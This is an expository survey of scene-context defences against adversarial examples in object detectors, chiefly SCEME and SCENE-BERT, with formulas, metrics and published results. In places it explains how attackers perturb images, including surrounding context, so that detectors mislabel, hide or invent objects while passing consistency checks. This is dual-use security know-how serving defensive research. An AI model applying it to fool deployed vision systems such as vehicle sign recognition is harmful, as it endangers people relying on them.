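# Scene-context consistency checks against adversarial examples, and the attacks that keep the scene plausible

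## What a context check is and what it is meant to catch

A context check is a defence for computer vision systems. It tests whether an object that a model detects in an image fits the rest of the scene, meaning the other objects, the background and the type of place. Researchers developed these checks to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. An attack that makes a model mistake one object for another tends to produce a label that doesn't fit the scene, and a context check treats this mismatch as a sign of tampering.

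The usual example is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. A neural network for recognising road signs then labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every image they took in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames they shot from a moving car. The network was a classifier that received a cropped picture of the sign and returned one label, so it could not check that label against the sign's surroundings.

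A stop sign usually stands at an intersection, near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. A speed limit sign usually does not, so a person would find it odd to see one there. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed training a network on the normal surroundings of each kind of object so that it could flag such oddities automatically.

### How an attack on a detector works

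Most work on context checks concerns object detectors, which handle whole scenes. For each object it finds, a detector returns a box around the object, a class label and a confidence score. Faster R-CNN, the detector that Li and colleagues set out to protect, first proposes many regions that might contain an object, often several for the same one, and then classifies each region. It treats regions without a convincing label as background.

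Training a detector means adjusting its internal parameters to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one. An attacker can run the same procedure with the parameters frozen and the image free to change. The attacker first writes down the output to aim for, say the same boxes as before but with "speed limit" in place of "stop sign", and then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For every pixel value, the gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would bring the output closer to the false one. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, write each step as

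$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta^{t},\,y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the output the attacker wants, and δ is the perturbation, which starts at zero. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each pixel value moves by the same step λ. The operation Π then clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε or falls outside the range 0 to 255.

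The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 10, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 110 to 130. Cai and colleagues took steps of 2, for at most 50 rounds, and tried budgets from 10 to 50. A budget of 10 is about 4% of the pixel scale and hard to notice, but a budget of 50 is about a fifth of the scale and probably noticeable.

A camera would miss very faint changes, so Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers visible and relied on people to ignore graffiti. They confined the perturbation to the surface of the sign, optimised it over many photographs with different distances, angles and lighting, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Work on context checks rarely includes physical tests like these. For the "physical" attacks in their large-scale experiments, Li and colleagues used software to paste sticker patterns into images, which, as they point out, favours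 the attacker.

### Changing, hiding and inventing objects

The stop sign with stickers is a misclassification attack, in which the detector still finds an object but gives it the wrong label. The attacked object is called the victim object, and the false label the attacker chooses is the target label. If any wrong label will do, the attack is untargeted. A hiding attack makes the detector miss the sign, either because the confidence score drops too low or because the detector classifies the region as background. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object where there is only background.

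A context check can detect some of these goals more easily than others. A false speed limit sign can clash with a zebra crossing, and so can a sign that the attacker makes the detector report where there is only a hedge. A missing stop sign clashes with very little, since many crossings have none. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, note that hiding attacks generally cause no context violation. To catch one, a check has to detect something wrong in a patch classified as background.

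On a real car, the order of difficulty can change again. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed whenever the sign could be detected, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. When the researchers tried published hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect, and the other two worked every time.

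An attack that fools a detector may not change how the car drives, and nearly all the success rates in this field are for detectors. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection included tests of the whole driving system.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model to compute a gradient. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters, and can train a copy on similar data. A black-box attacker knows neither, and commonly uses a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on their own surrogate model and hoping that it also works on the unknown one. The attacks on commercial cars were of this last kind. About two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed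 assume white-box knowledge, and 9.3% are black-box.

When a detector is paired with a context check, an attacker may know about the detector, the check, or both, and papers do not always specify which. Li and colleagues describe their attacker as a strong white-box one, with access to the detector's parameters and training data. But that attacker perturbs one object and optimises only against the detector. Results under these conditions show how well a check catches attackers who do not know about it or who ignore it.

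An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which gave later researchers good reason to test their defences this way. Yet Shen and colleagues found some form of adaptive evaluation in only three of the eight defence papers they surveyed, and they list the robustness of Li and colleagues' check to such attacks as unknown.

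### Four kinds of context, and where the images come from

Li and colleagues separate four kinds of context. The first comes from the object itself. If a detector proposes five overlapping regions for one sign, all five should get the same label, and a region with a different label is suspect. The second comes from other objects, and covers which classes tend to appear together and their relative positions and sizes. The third is the background, including things the detector may have no label for, such as road markings. The fourth is the scene as a whole, which Li and colleagues treat as one very large region. An intersection, for example, makes some objects likely and others unlikely, regardless of what else is in the picture.

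The relations between objects are the easiest to write down. A co-occurrence matrix is a table of how often each pair of object classes appears in the same image. In 2022, Cai and colleagues used one to build a simple check that passes a list of detected objects only if every pair on it has appeared together in at least one training image. In their example, an attacker turns a crosswalk into a boat, and the list fails because boats and stop signs do not appear together in the training images. The check ignores where objects are and how big they are, so a boat in the sky can pass.

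Shen and colleagues classify context checks as a type of consistency checking, which compares a result with another source of information or with a property that should hold regardless. Six of the nine defences they list are consistency checks. Some of these use evidence from outside the single image, such as a second sensor or an object's path over time.

The amount of context a check can use depends on the images, most of which come from two public datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects and about 2.3 labelled objects per image. MS COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), averages 7.7. They wanted cluttered, ordinary scenes, and found them partly by searching a photo site for pairs such as "dog + car" instead of single objects. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single class of object, against more than 60% in VOC, so a check that compares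 different classes cannot work on most VOC images. Both attack studies led by Cai avoided this problem by selecting images with two to six objects.

The stop sign example also doesn't fit the datasets well. Lin and colleagues planned 91 classes for COCO but released 80, dropping "street sign" as too ambiguous to label and keeping "stop sign" as its own class. Neither dataset has labels for speed limit signs or zebra crossings, and VOC has none for road signs at all. A detector with these labels therefore cannot mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a check on its labels cannot use the crossing as context. The experiments mostly test the same idea on other objects, such as horses mislabeled as boats and cars mislabeled as television sets.

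### How to score a check

A context check typically gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that set off the alarm, and recall is the share of attacked inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. For example, Li and colleagues' check caught 54% of altered stop signs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 93% at 10%.

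AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes a check's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that the check scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but a check with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates that a working system would need. Yin and colleagues set their threshold so that 10% of clean images raise an alarm, which would mean about three false alarms a second on a 30-frame-per-second camera.

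Li and colleagues score regions, while Yin and colleagues score a whole image by its most suspicious region, so rates from the two kinds of test are not interchangeable. If a clean image had ten regions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the image as a whole would have a nearly 10% chance of one.

Two further measures describe how often the attacker succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, 90 fool the detector, and the check flags 45 of those 90. The bypass rate, the share of detector-fooling attacks that the check fails to flag, is 50%. The joint success rate, the share of all attempts that both fool the detector and pass the check, is 45%. A high bypass rate alone can make an attack look more effective than it is, because it leaves out every attempt that failed to fool the detector.

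Researchers use the term "fooling rate" for two different quantities. Yin and colleagues use it for the share of attempts that fool the detector, whether or not the context check catches them, which is 90% in the example. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, also ignore any check and count an attack as successful when the detector reports the target label in a box that sufficiently overlaps the victim object. A year later, in the zero-query paper, Cai and colleagues require that the attack also pass the context check, so their fooling rate is the joint success rate, 45% in the example. The change in meaning is easy to miss because the three papers share several authors.

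### The assumption behind the defence

The defence assumes that an attacker who tampers with one object leaves the evidence around it alone. This is nearly true for an attacker using stickers. Eykholt and colleagues note that such an attacker cannot control what lies behind a road sign, and that the background changes anyway as the car approaches. The assumption is much weaker for someone who can edit the digital image. The budget ε limits how much each pixel may change, but not which pixels, so the attacker can alter the crossing as well as the sign. Yin and colleagues alter the stop sign scene this way, so that the sign is detected as a speed limit, and perturb the rest of the picture until the other detections agree with it.

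An attack on one object may also affect its neighbours. Cai and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that detectors use the whole image, so the detection of one object often depends on the others. This makes detectors harder to attack than classifiers, even without a context check. The same dependence can also mislead a check. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the attack alters a horse and the check also flags the person beside it, though they report that this rarely happens.

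A context check adds a condition to the attacker's optimisation, but it may not make the attack materially harder. The attacker already needs a perturbation within the budget that produces the target label. With the check in place, the same perturbation must also keep the suspicion score below the alarm threshold. If few perturbations can do both, attackers should succeed much less often, or need a larger budget or better knowledge of the system. If many can, the check gives the defender little protection while still raising false alarms.

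## SCEME: learning the usual surroundings of each object class

In 2020, Li and colleagues proposed a check called SCEME, short for Structure ContExt ModEl. It learns from ordinary images, rather than from written rules about what belongs where. It learns which internal signals a detector produces when it finds, say, a boat, and raises an alarm when a region labelled "boat" produces different ones. These signals describe both the region itself and its relation to everything around it, so a good result for SCEME does not necessarily show that context helped.

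### From regions to a graph

SCEME is built on Faster R-CNN and leaves that detector's parameters unchanged. Faster R-CNN proposes regions, and a pooling step turns each one, whatever its size, into a fixed-length list of numbers called the feature vector *r*. The detector uses *r* to choose the region's label. Li and colleagues treat every region as a node in a graph, add a node for the whole image, and connect each node to all the others.

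Each region then receives a message through its connections to all the other regions. The message is a weighted sum of their feature vectors, with weights set by an attention mechanism that compares the regions' positions, sizes and appearance. The training data do not mark which regions matter to which, so a patch of zebra crossing can contribute to the message for a stop sign even without a label. Each region also receives a second message from the whole-image node.

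Each message goes into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network component that blends new information into a stored vector. The stored vector here is *r*, and the new information is the message *v*. In its standard form the unit computes

$$\gamma_r=\sigma(W_r v+U_r r),\qquad \gamma_u=\sigma(W_u v+U_u r)$$

$$\tilde r=\tanh\left(Wv+U(\gamma_r\odot r)\right),\qquad r_{\text{new}}=\gamma_u\odot r+(1-\gamma_u)\odot\tilde r$$

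The *W* and *U* matrices hold learned parameters, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate γ<sub>r</sub> controls how much of the old vector goes into the candidate r̃, and the update gate γ<sub>u</sub> controls how much of the old vector is kept in the new one. Where an entry of γ<sub>u</sub> is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 times the region's own feature plus 0.1 times the candidate.

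One GRU processes the message from the other regions, a second processes the message from the whole image, and SCEME averages their outputs. Li and colleagues train the network on ordinary object detection, so the averaged vector has to yield the right label and box. During training they also blank out random parts of *r*, which forces the network to rely on the surroundings. The trained network detects objects better than the original Faster R-CNN, but the consistency check uses the GRUs' gates instead of the network's labels.

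### The context profile and the autoencoders

For each region, Li and colleagues collect the feature vector and the four gate vectors, two from each GRU, into what they call a context profile:

$$x=[\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

The gates record how strongly the network mixed the surroundings into each entry of this region's features, not which objects are nearby. The hypothesis is that each class has a typical profile, because objects of the same class, such as stop signs, look alike and tend to have similar things around them.

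Li and colleagues train one autoencoder per class to learn what is typical for that class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. It does this well only for inputs that share the patterns of its training data, and it distorts unfamiliar ones. The size of the distortion is the reconstruction error. The training profiles all come from clean images, so the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. One extra autoencoder covers the background, so SCEME still has something to test when an attack makes an object vanish.

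At test time, SCEME chooses the autoencoder that matches the label from Faster R-CNN. Suppose an attack makes Faster R-CNN label a horse with a rider as a "boat". SCEME feeds the region's profile to the boat autoencoder, which has learned to compress only boat profiles and so reconstructs this one poorly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SCEME flags the region. Without the attack, the same region would have gone to the horse autoencoder and probably passed.

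A large error can arise because the features are odd for a boat, because the gates are odd for a boat, or because the two don't go together, and the alarm is the same in each case. An attacker only has to change a horse's features enough for Faster R-CNN to label it "boat", so the altered features may still be quite unlike a real boat's. SCEME can therefore catch an attack from the object's features alone.

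### Results against six attacks

Li and colleagues tested misclassification, hiding and appearing attacks, each in a digital and a "physical" form. The digital attacks change pixel values inside the box around one object, and the physical ones use the digitally pasted stickers. The autoencoders covered all 20 VOC classes and 11 of the 80 COCO classes. Those 11 were the stop sign and the ten classes with the most training profiles, such as person, car, chair and giraffe.

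The comparison includes feature squeezing, an earlier defence that ignores context. It reduces the colour depth of a picture, smooths the picture, and flags it if the prediction changes much. Li and colleagues adapted it for cropped objects. The scores are AUCs for regions.

| Dataset and method | Digital misclassification | Digital hiding | Digital appearing | Sticker misclassification | Sticker hiding | Sticker appearing |
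|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC: feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.597 | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.653 |
| VOC: co-occurrence graph | 0.675 | – | – | 0.810 | – | – |
| VOC: SCEME, *r* only | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| VOC: SCEME, full profile | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| COCO: feature squeezing | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.578 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.540 |
| COCO: co-occurrence graph | 0.605 | – | – | 0.546 | – | – |
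| COCO: SCEME, *r* only | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 | 0.972 | 0.954 | 0.971 |
| COCO: SCEME, full profile | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.989 |

The full profile scores above 0.93 in ten of the twelve tests. The two exceptions are the digital appearing attacks, which are much harder to detect when the invented object doesn't overlap a real one. When it overlapped a real object by 40 to 50%, the AUC was 0.924 on VOC and 0.910 on COCO. With no overlap, the AUC fell to 0.748 on VOC and 0.769 on COCO.

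The short class list on COCO is a bigger limitation than readers might assume from the high scores. Li and colleagues left out most classes so that each autoencoder would have enough profiles to learn from. COCO is very uneven, with more than 100,000 labelled people and fewer than 1,000 hair dryers. They tested only false labels that had an autoencoder. In the system as built, an attacker could choose any of the other 69 classes as the target label, and no autoencoder would check it.

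### How much of the result is due to context

The rows marked "*r* only" come from a version of SCEME whose autoencoders receive the feature vector without the gates. For digital misclassification on VOC, this version reaches 0.866, compared with 0.938 for the full profile. Since guessing gives 0.5, appearance features alone account for about five sixths of the improvement over guessing. But adding the gates more than halves the chance of ranking a clean region as more suspicious than an attacked one, from 13.4% to 6.2%.

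SCEME's highest scores in the digital tests are on hiding attacks, but they are the weakest evidence that context helps, because the gates add only 0.005 on VOC and 0.008 on COCO. This fits the observation that a missing object rarely makes a scene look wrong. SCEME catches these attacks because a region with the features of a horse doesn't match the "background" class, whatever surrounds it.

Li and colleagues built the co-occurrence graph as a baseline that tests context without appearance features. It takes the 20 most confident regions in an image and links the suspect region to each of the others. The nodes hold the detector's class probabilities, and the links hold the training-set frequencies of class pairs. The method then compares the class pairs that the image implies, given the suspect label, with those expected from the training data. For digital misclassification, it scores 0.675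 on VOC and 0.605 on COCO, below feature squeezing on both. It can't handle hiding or appearing attacks, because "background" has no co-occurrence statistics.

The graph does worse on COCO, which is surprising because COCO images contain more objects and so give it more pairs to compare. The choice of target labels may explain this. People, cars, chairs and bowls appear with so many other things that a false "person" seldom makes an unlikely pair. The graph is also a simple model, so a more complex one might do better using labels alone.

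None of this cleanly separates the contribution of context from that of appearance, because the feature vector *r* already contains some context. Faster R-CNN runs the whole image through many layers of filters and then takes the region's features from the result, rather than cutting the region out and processing it separately. Each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the area of the image that can influence one value, its receptive field, grows with depth and eventually covers the entire image. So the "appearance" of a stop sign in *r* may include traces of the road.

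Other experiments confirm that detectors depend on these traces. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put an adversarial patch covering less than 6% of the picture in the top-left corner of VOC images, away from every object of the class under attack. YOLOv2's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, fell from 76 to 55 on the attacked classes, while a plain white patch or random noise in the same place did no harm. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) kept the objects unchanged but replaced their backgrounds with other natural scenes. In images with a single object, Faster R-CNN missed 227% more objects. Some of that increase could come from the cutting and pasting, but they found the same kind of dependence in unedited COCO photographs.

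The "*r* only" score therefore includes some context. The gates also include some appearance, because the GRU computes them from both *r* and the message. Context may therefore have contributed more or less than the 0.072 difference on VOC. Testing autoencoders on the gates alone, and on features from a tightly cropped object, would have narrowed the range, but Li and colleagues report neither test.

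Li and colleagues report how the AUC varies with the number of objects in the image, and the results give some reason to doubt that SCEME works mainly by comparing objects. For digital misclassification attacks, SCEME does best on both datasets when the image has only one object, so there is no other object to compare it with. On VOC, the AUC falls from 0.927 with one object to 0.888 with three, then recovers only to 0.912 with six. On COCO, it falls from 0.976 with one object to 0.891 with four, then recovers to 0.965 with six. Li and colleagues attribute the dip to the smaller size of objects in crowded images, which leaves fewer overlapping regions per object, and the recovery to context between objects. Their account fits appearing attacks better, since the AUC on VOC rises from 0.829 with one object to 0.968 with six.

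The number of overlapping regions has a clearer effect. When Faster R-CNN proposes one to three regions for the attacked object, the AUC for detecting digital misclassification attacks on VOC is 0.830, and with nine to twelve regions it is 0.950. Feature squeezing shows no such trend. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that regions on the same object serve as checks on one another. But part of the rise may occur because they count an attack as detected if any one of the object's regions is flagged, so an object with more regions gives the check more chances, whereas feature squeezing has only a single crop to test.

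Much the same research group later raised a similar doubt. In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) show two attacks that SCEME missed even though the false labels plainly didn't fit the scene: a bird labeled as a boat and a horse labeled as a dining table. They suspect that the autoencoders rely too much on visual features and too little on context. Two examples aren't enough to confirm this, but it is consistent with the ablation. SCEME is probably best thought of as a detector of unusual features, with context providing a useful improvement.

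### The stop sign test and the cost of false alarms

That margin matters most at the false positive rates a working system would need. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 stop signs from COCO, causing Faster R-CNN to mislabel all of them, and measured how many SCEME detected at different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
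| SCEME, *r* only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME, full profile | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

The gates add two percentage points of recall at a 10% false positive rate. At 0.1%, they add 21 points and catch about 1.6 times as many attacks. The AUCs don't show this difference, so the ablation in the larger table somewhat understates how much the gates help.

The test is probably easier than the example that motivates it. COCO has no speed limit label, so the attacked stop signs must have been classified as something else, presumably one of the other classes with an autoencoder, such as a car, a bowl or a giraffe. A speed limit sign is more like a stop sign than any of these are. Both are flat signs on poles at the side of a road, so their features and surroundings should be harder to tell apart.

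Even a recall of 54% with one false alarm per thousand can leave the defender with mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of objects under attack, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose one object in 10,000 is under attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SCEME has a 54% chance of catching that attack and produces about ten false alarms per 10,000 objects, so about one alarm in twenty is real (0.54 / (0.54 + 10)). At a 1% rate, it catches 74% of attacks but produces about 100 false alarms, and only one alarm in 136 is real. For half the alarms to be real at a recall of 54%, the false positive rate would have to be around 0.005%, far below the lowest rate in the test.

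The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If one object in 100 were under attack, about 85% of the alarms at the 0.1% setting would be real. The calculation also treats each object as one region, but SCEME tests every region separately and an object often has several, so there would be more false alarms per object. Nineteen false alarms for each real one would be acceptable in a system that stores suspicious images for a person to review later, but not in a car that brakes at every alarm.

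### False alarms on neighbours and in unusual scenes

Message passing directly causes some false alarms, such as the one on the person beside the altered horse in the example from Li and colleagues. The person's pixels are unchanged, and the label "person" is correct. But the message for the person's region is a weighted sum of the other regions' features, including the horse's, which the attack has changed. The new message produces different gates, so the person's profile moves away from those the person autoencoder learned, and its reconstruction error rises.

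This does no harm in a system that only needs to flag suspect images, because the image really is under attack. It matters if the system is supposed to discard the attacked object and keep the rest. Li and colleagues say such errors are rare because the person's own features and other surroundings usually keep the profile close enough to normal. The same link also lets an attacker influence one object's profile by changing pixels elsewhere, and a 2021 adaptive attack on SCEME used this.

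Unusual but honest scenes are a less tractable source of false alarms. A cow on a beach doesn't fit its surroundings either. Whether two classes fit together is often measured with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often they share an image with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

The measure runs from −1 for pairs that never occur together to 1 for pairs that always do, and 0 means the two classes are independent. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used it to sort the COCO images of each class by whether the other objects in them were typical or atypical for that class. Models from five families, including recent detectors and large multimodal models, scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the atypical images. Training on more data did not close the gap.

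Li and colleagues took their clean images from the same datasets they trained on, where objects rarely appear in unusual surroundings, and they do not report a separate false positive rate for such images. That rate is probably higher than the overall one. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that a strange background mostly makes detectors miss an object and seldom makes them detect one that isn't there. SCEME would then send the missed object's region to the background autoencoder, where a miss without any attack could look much like a hiding attack.

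*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable test set. It replaces objects in COCO images with generated ones and sorts the 97,722 resulting images by whether the new object fits the scene. Because every image contains a generated object, a researcher could compare false alarms on objects that fit and objects that don't without mistaking traces of the image generator for an effect of context.

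### Later relatives and re-tests

Recent work still checks for consistency but has mostly moved away from SCEME's design. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector's output with that of a second model that outlines each object pixel by pixel. They count the objects that match in both location and label, divide that count by the number of objects each model found, and use the harmonic mean of the two shares as a score. A low score raises an alarm. If the detector finds ten objects, the second model finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

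On 1,000 driving images, the best pairs of models reached an AUC of 0.999. Chen and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack that fools both models and pushes their outputs towards agreement, and the AUC was still 0.95. Most context checks do worse under attack, but these attacks were crude. They perturbed the whole image with a budget of 16 and ruined nearly every detection. In one typical case, the detector's mean average precision fell from 30.2 to 0.18. An attacker who changes a single sign among ten objects would lower the agreement score by only about a tenth, and clean images average just 0.91 for the pair in the adaptive test. Chen and colleagues did detect a physical patch on traffic signs in real time, and SCEME was never tested this way.

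Two papers use context for related problems. *Enhancing Egocentric Object Detection in Static Environments using Graph-based Spatial Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a graph network that learns which objects occur together and where. It replaces labels that don't fit with more plausible ones, which SCEME doesn't attempt, and it improved the accuracy of both detectors in the test. The errors in that test were ordinary mistakes, with no attacker who could adapt to the graph. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) uses context to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. The model's confidence in a normal object changes with the scene but stays high for an object carrying a trigger, so the method flags objects whose confidence changes too little.

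No group outside the original one appears to have published a replication of SCEME. The two re-tests come from Riverside, where most of its designers worked, and both score whole images. In the multi-object study, Yin and colleagues perturbed entire VOC images with a budget of 10 and left out images with only one object. SCEME's AUC was 0.93 for misclassification, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing attacks, close to the original figures. The ADC paper shows similar performance less favorably, as the share of attacks that passed the check at a false positive rate of 10%. On VOC, Yin and colleagues found that this share was 20% for ordinary misclassification attacks, 30% for hiding attacks and 44% for appearing attacks. On COCO, it was between 11% and 19%. These attacks were not designed to evade the check.

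SCEME uses Faster R-CNN's internal features, so any change to the detector means retraining the graph network and all the autoencoders. It also has to process hundreds of proposed regions per image. It can't be attached to a single-stage detector such as YOLO, which has no separate step for proposing regions.

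## SCENE-BERT: judging the list of detected labels as a sentence

SCENE-BERT, which Yin and colleagues built in 2021, avoids SCEME's dependence on one detector because it needs only the label and position of each detected object. It writes these out as a sentence and uses a language model to measure how well each word fits the others. If a detector reports a bus and a toothbrush, for example, the model might predict a traffic signal beside the bus and a cup beside the toothbrush. Neither prediction matches what the detector reported, which suggests tampering.

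SCENE-BERT has no access to the pixels, so it can't detect an attack from the altered object's unusual visual features, as SCEME often seems to do. Its results show how well attacks can be detected from the labels alone.

### Turning detections into words

Yin and colleagues divide the image into a 3×3 grid and number the cells from 0 to 8, row by row from the top left. The centre of an object's box determines its cell. Each word combines a cell and a class, so "car in cell 7" and "car in cell 8" are different words. The 20 VOC classes give 180 words and the 80 COCO classes give 720. They chose a coarse grid to keep the vocabulary small and so that an attack that shifts a box slightly will usually leave the word unchanged.

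The language has no verbs or prepositions. Yin and colleagues left out relations such as "man riding a horse" because the systems that detect them made too many mistakes even on clean images. A sentence lists the words in order of cell number.

The language model is a version of BERT. Training hides random words in each sentence and adjusts the model's parameters to make the hidden words more probable. The sentences come from the human-made labels of VOC and COCO, so training requires no detector or examples of attacks.

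To test an image, SCENE-BERT hides each of its *n* words in turn and computes that word's probability from the rest. The lowest probability is the score of the whole image:

$$s=\min_{1\le i\le n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_n)$$

SCENE-BERT flags the image if *s* is below a threshold. Taking the minimum makes sense because the defender doesn't know which object the attacker changed, and in an average, the scores of seven ordinary words could offset the low score of an absurd one.

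The threshold has to be low, because many words could fill the same blank. To measure how hard it is to predict an object from its surroundings, Yang and colleagues trained a network to name the object that had originally stood in a replaced region of a COCO image, using the pixels of the whole scene. Its top prediction was right 16% of the time, and its top five included the right answer 43% of the time. A simpler method, which ranked classes by how often they appear with the other objects in the image, was right 1.5% of the time, barely better than the 1.25% expected by chance. SCENE-BERT's language model is more capable than that method, but a check that required the detected label to be the model's top prediction would probably still flag a large share of clean images.

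### An elephant, two cars and a truck

Yin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a photograph of an elephant among vehicles. The elephant's centre is at (0.75, 0.62), measured as fractions of the image's width and height from the top left corner. This point is in the right column and middle row, which is cell 5. One car, at (0.53, 0.72), is in cell 7. The other car, at (0.89, 0.77), and the truck, at (0.75, 0.73), are in cell 8. The sentence is therefore "elephant in 5, car in 7, car in 8, truck in 8".

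The scores below are invented, to show how the check would treat the clean image and three possible attacks on it.

| Hidden word | Clean image | Truck labelled "oven" | Truck labelled "bus" | Elephant made to vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant in 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | – |
| Car in 7 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Car in 8 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Truck in 8, or its false label | 0.11 | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
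| **Image score (lowest)** | **0.04** | **0.0004** | **0.03** | **0.15** |

With a threshold of 0.02, the clean image passes. Its lowest score is for the elephant, which is rare in traffic. In the attacked image, the oven scores far below the threshold. It also lowers the scores of the other three words, because it is now part of their context, and the elephant falls below the threshold too. A low score is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the list, but it doesn't reliably show which object the attacker altered.

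The bus passes because buses appear beside cars about as often as trucks do. When the elephant vanishes, the image score rises from 0.04 to 0.15, so the attacked image seems more ordinary than the clean one.

### Results with two detectors

Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks for each goal on each dataset, except for hiding attacks on VOC, where too few images had enough objects. They tested SCENE-BERT with Faster R-CNN and with YOLO, and compared it with feature squeezing, the older defence that ignores context. The scores are AUCs for whole images.

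| Dataset and detector | Check | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
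| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Labels alone are quite informative about misclassified and invented objects. For misclassification, SCENE-BERT scores well above the co-occurrence graph used as SCEME's baseline. The graph's scores are for regions and a different set of attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that the graph's simplicity limited its performance. On VOC, SCENE-BERT scores about the same as SCEME for appearing attacks (0.88 against 0.87) and a little lower for misclassification (0.88 against 0.93).

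The misclassification scores depend on which false labels the attacks used, and Yin and colleagues don't specify how they chose those labels. If most were random, most would be easy to catch, since a random label rarely fits the scene. An attacker who picks labels that fit the scene would evade detection more often than the table suggests.

SCENE-BERT detects hiding attacks much less well than SCEME on VOC (0.74 against 0.95) and is close to guessing on COCO (0.55). SCEME can still compare the hidden object's visual features with the label "background". SCENE-BERT receives only a list with one word missing, so it can detect the attack only if the remaining words become less probable without that word. In a scene with three objects, each remaining word loses one of its two neighbours, but in a scene with eight it loses only one of seven. Often another object of the same class also remains,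 and a street with six people is about as normal as one with seven. COCO images are much more crowded than VOC images, which fits the lower score on COCO. Yin and colleagues add that hiding one object can still leave another out of place in special cases, such as a watch with no person to wear it and no table to lie on.

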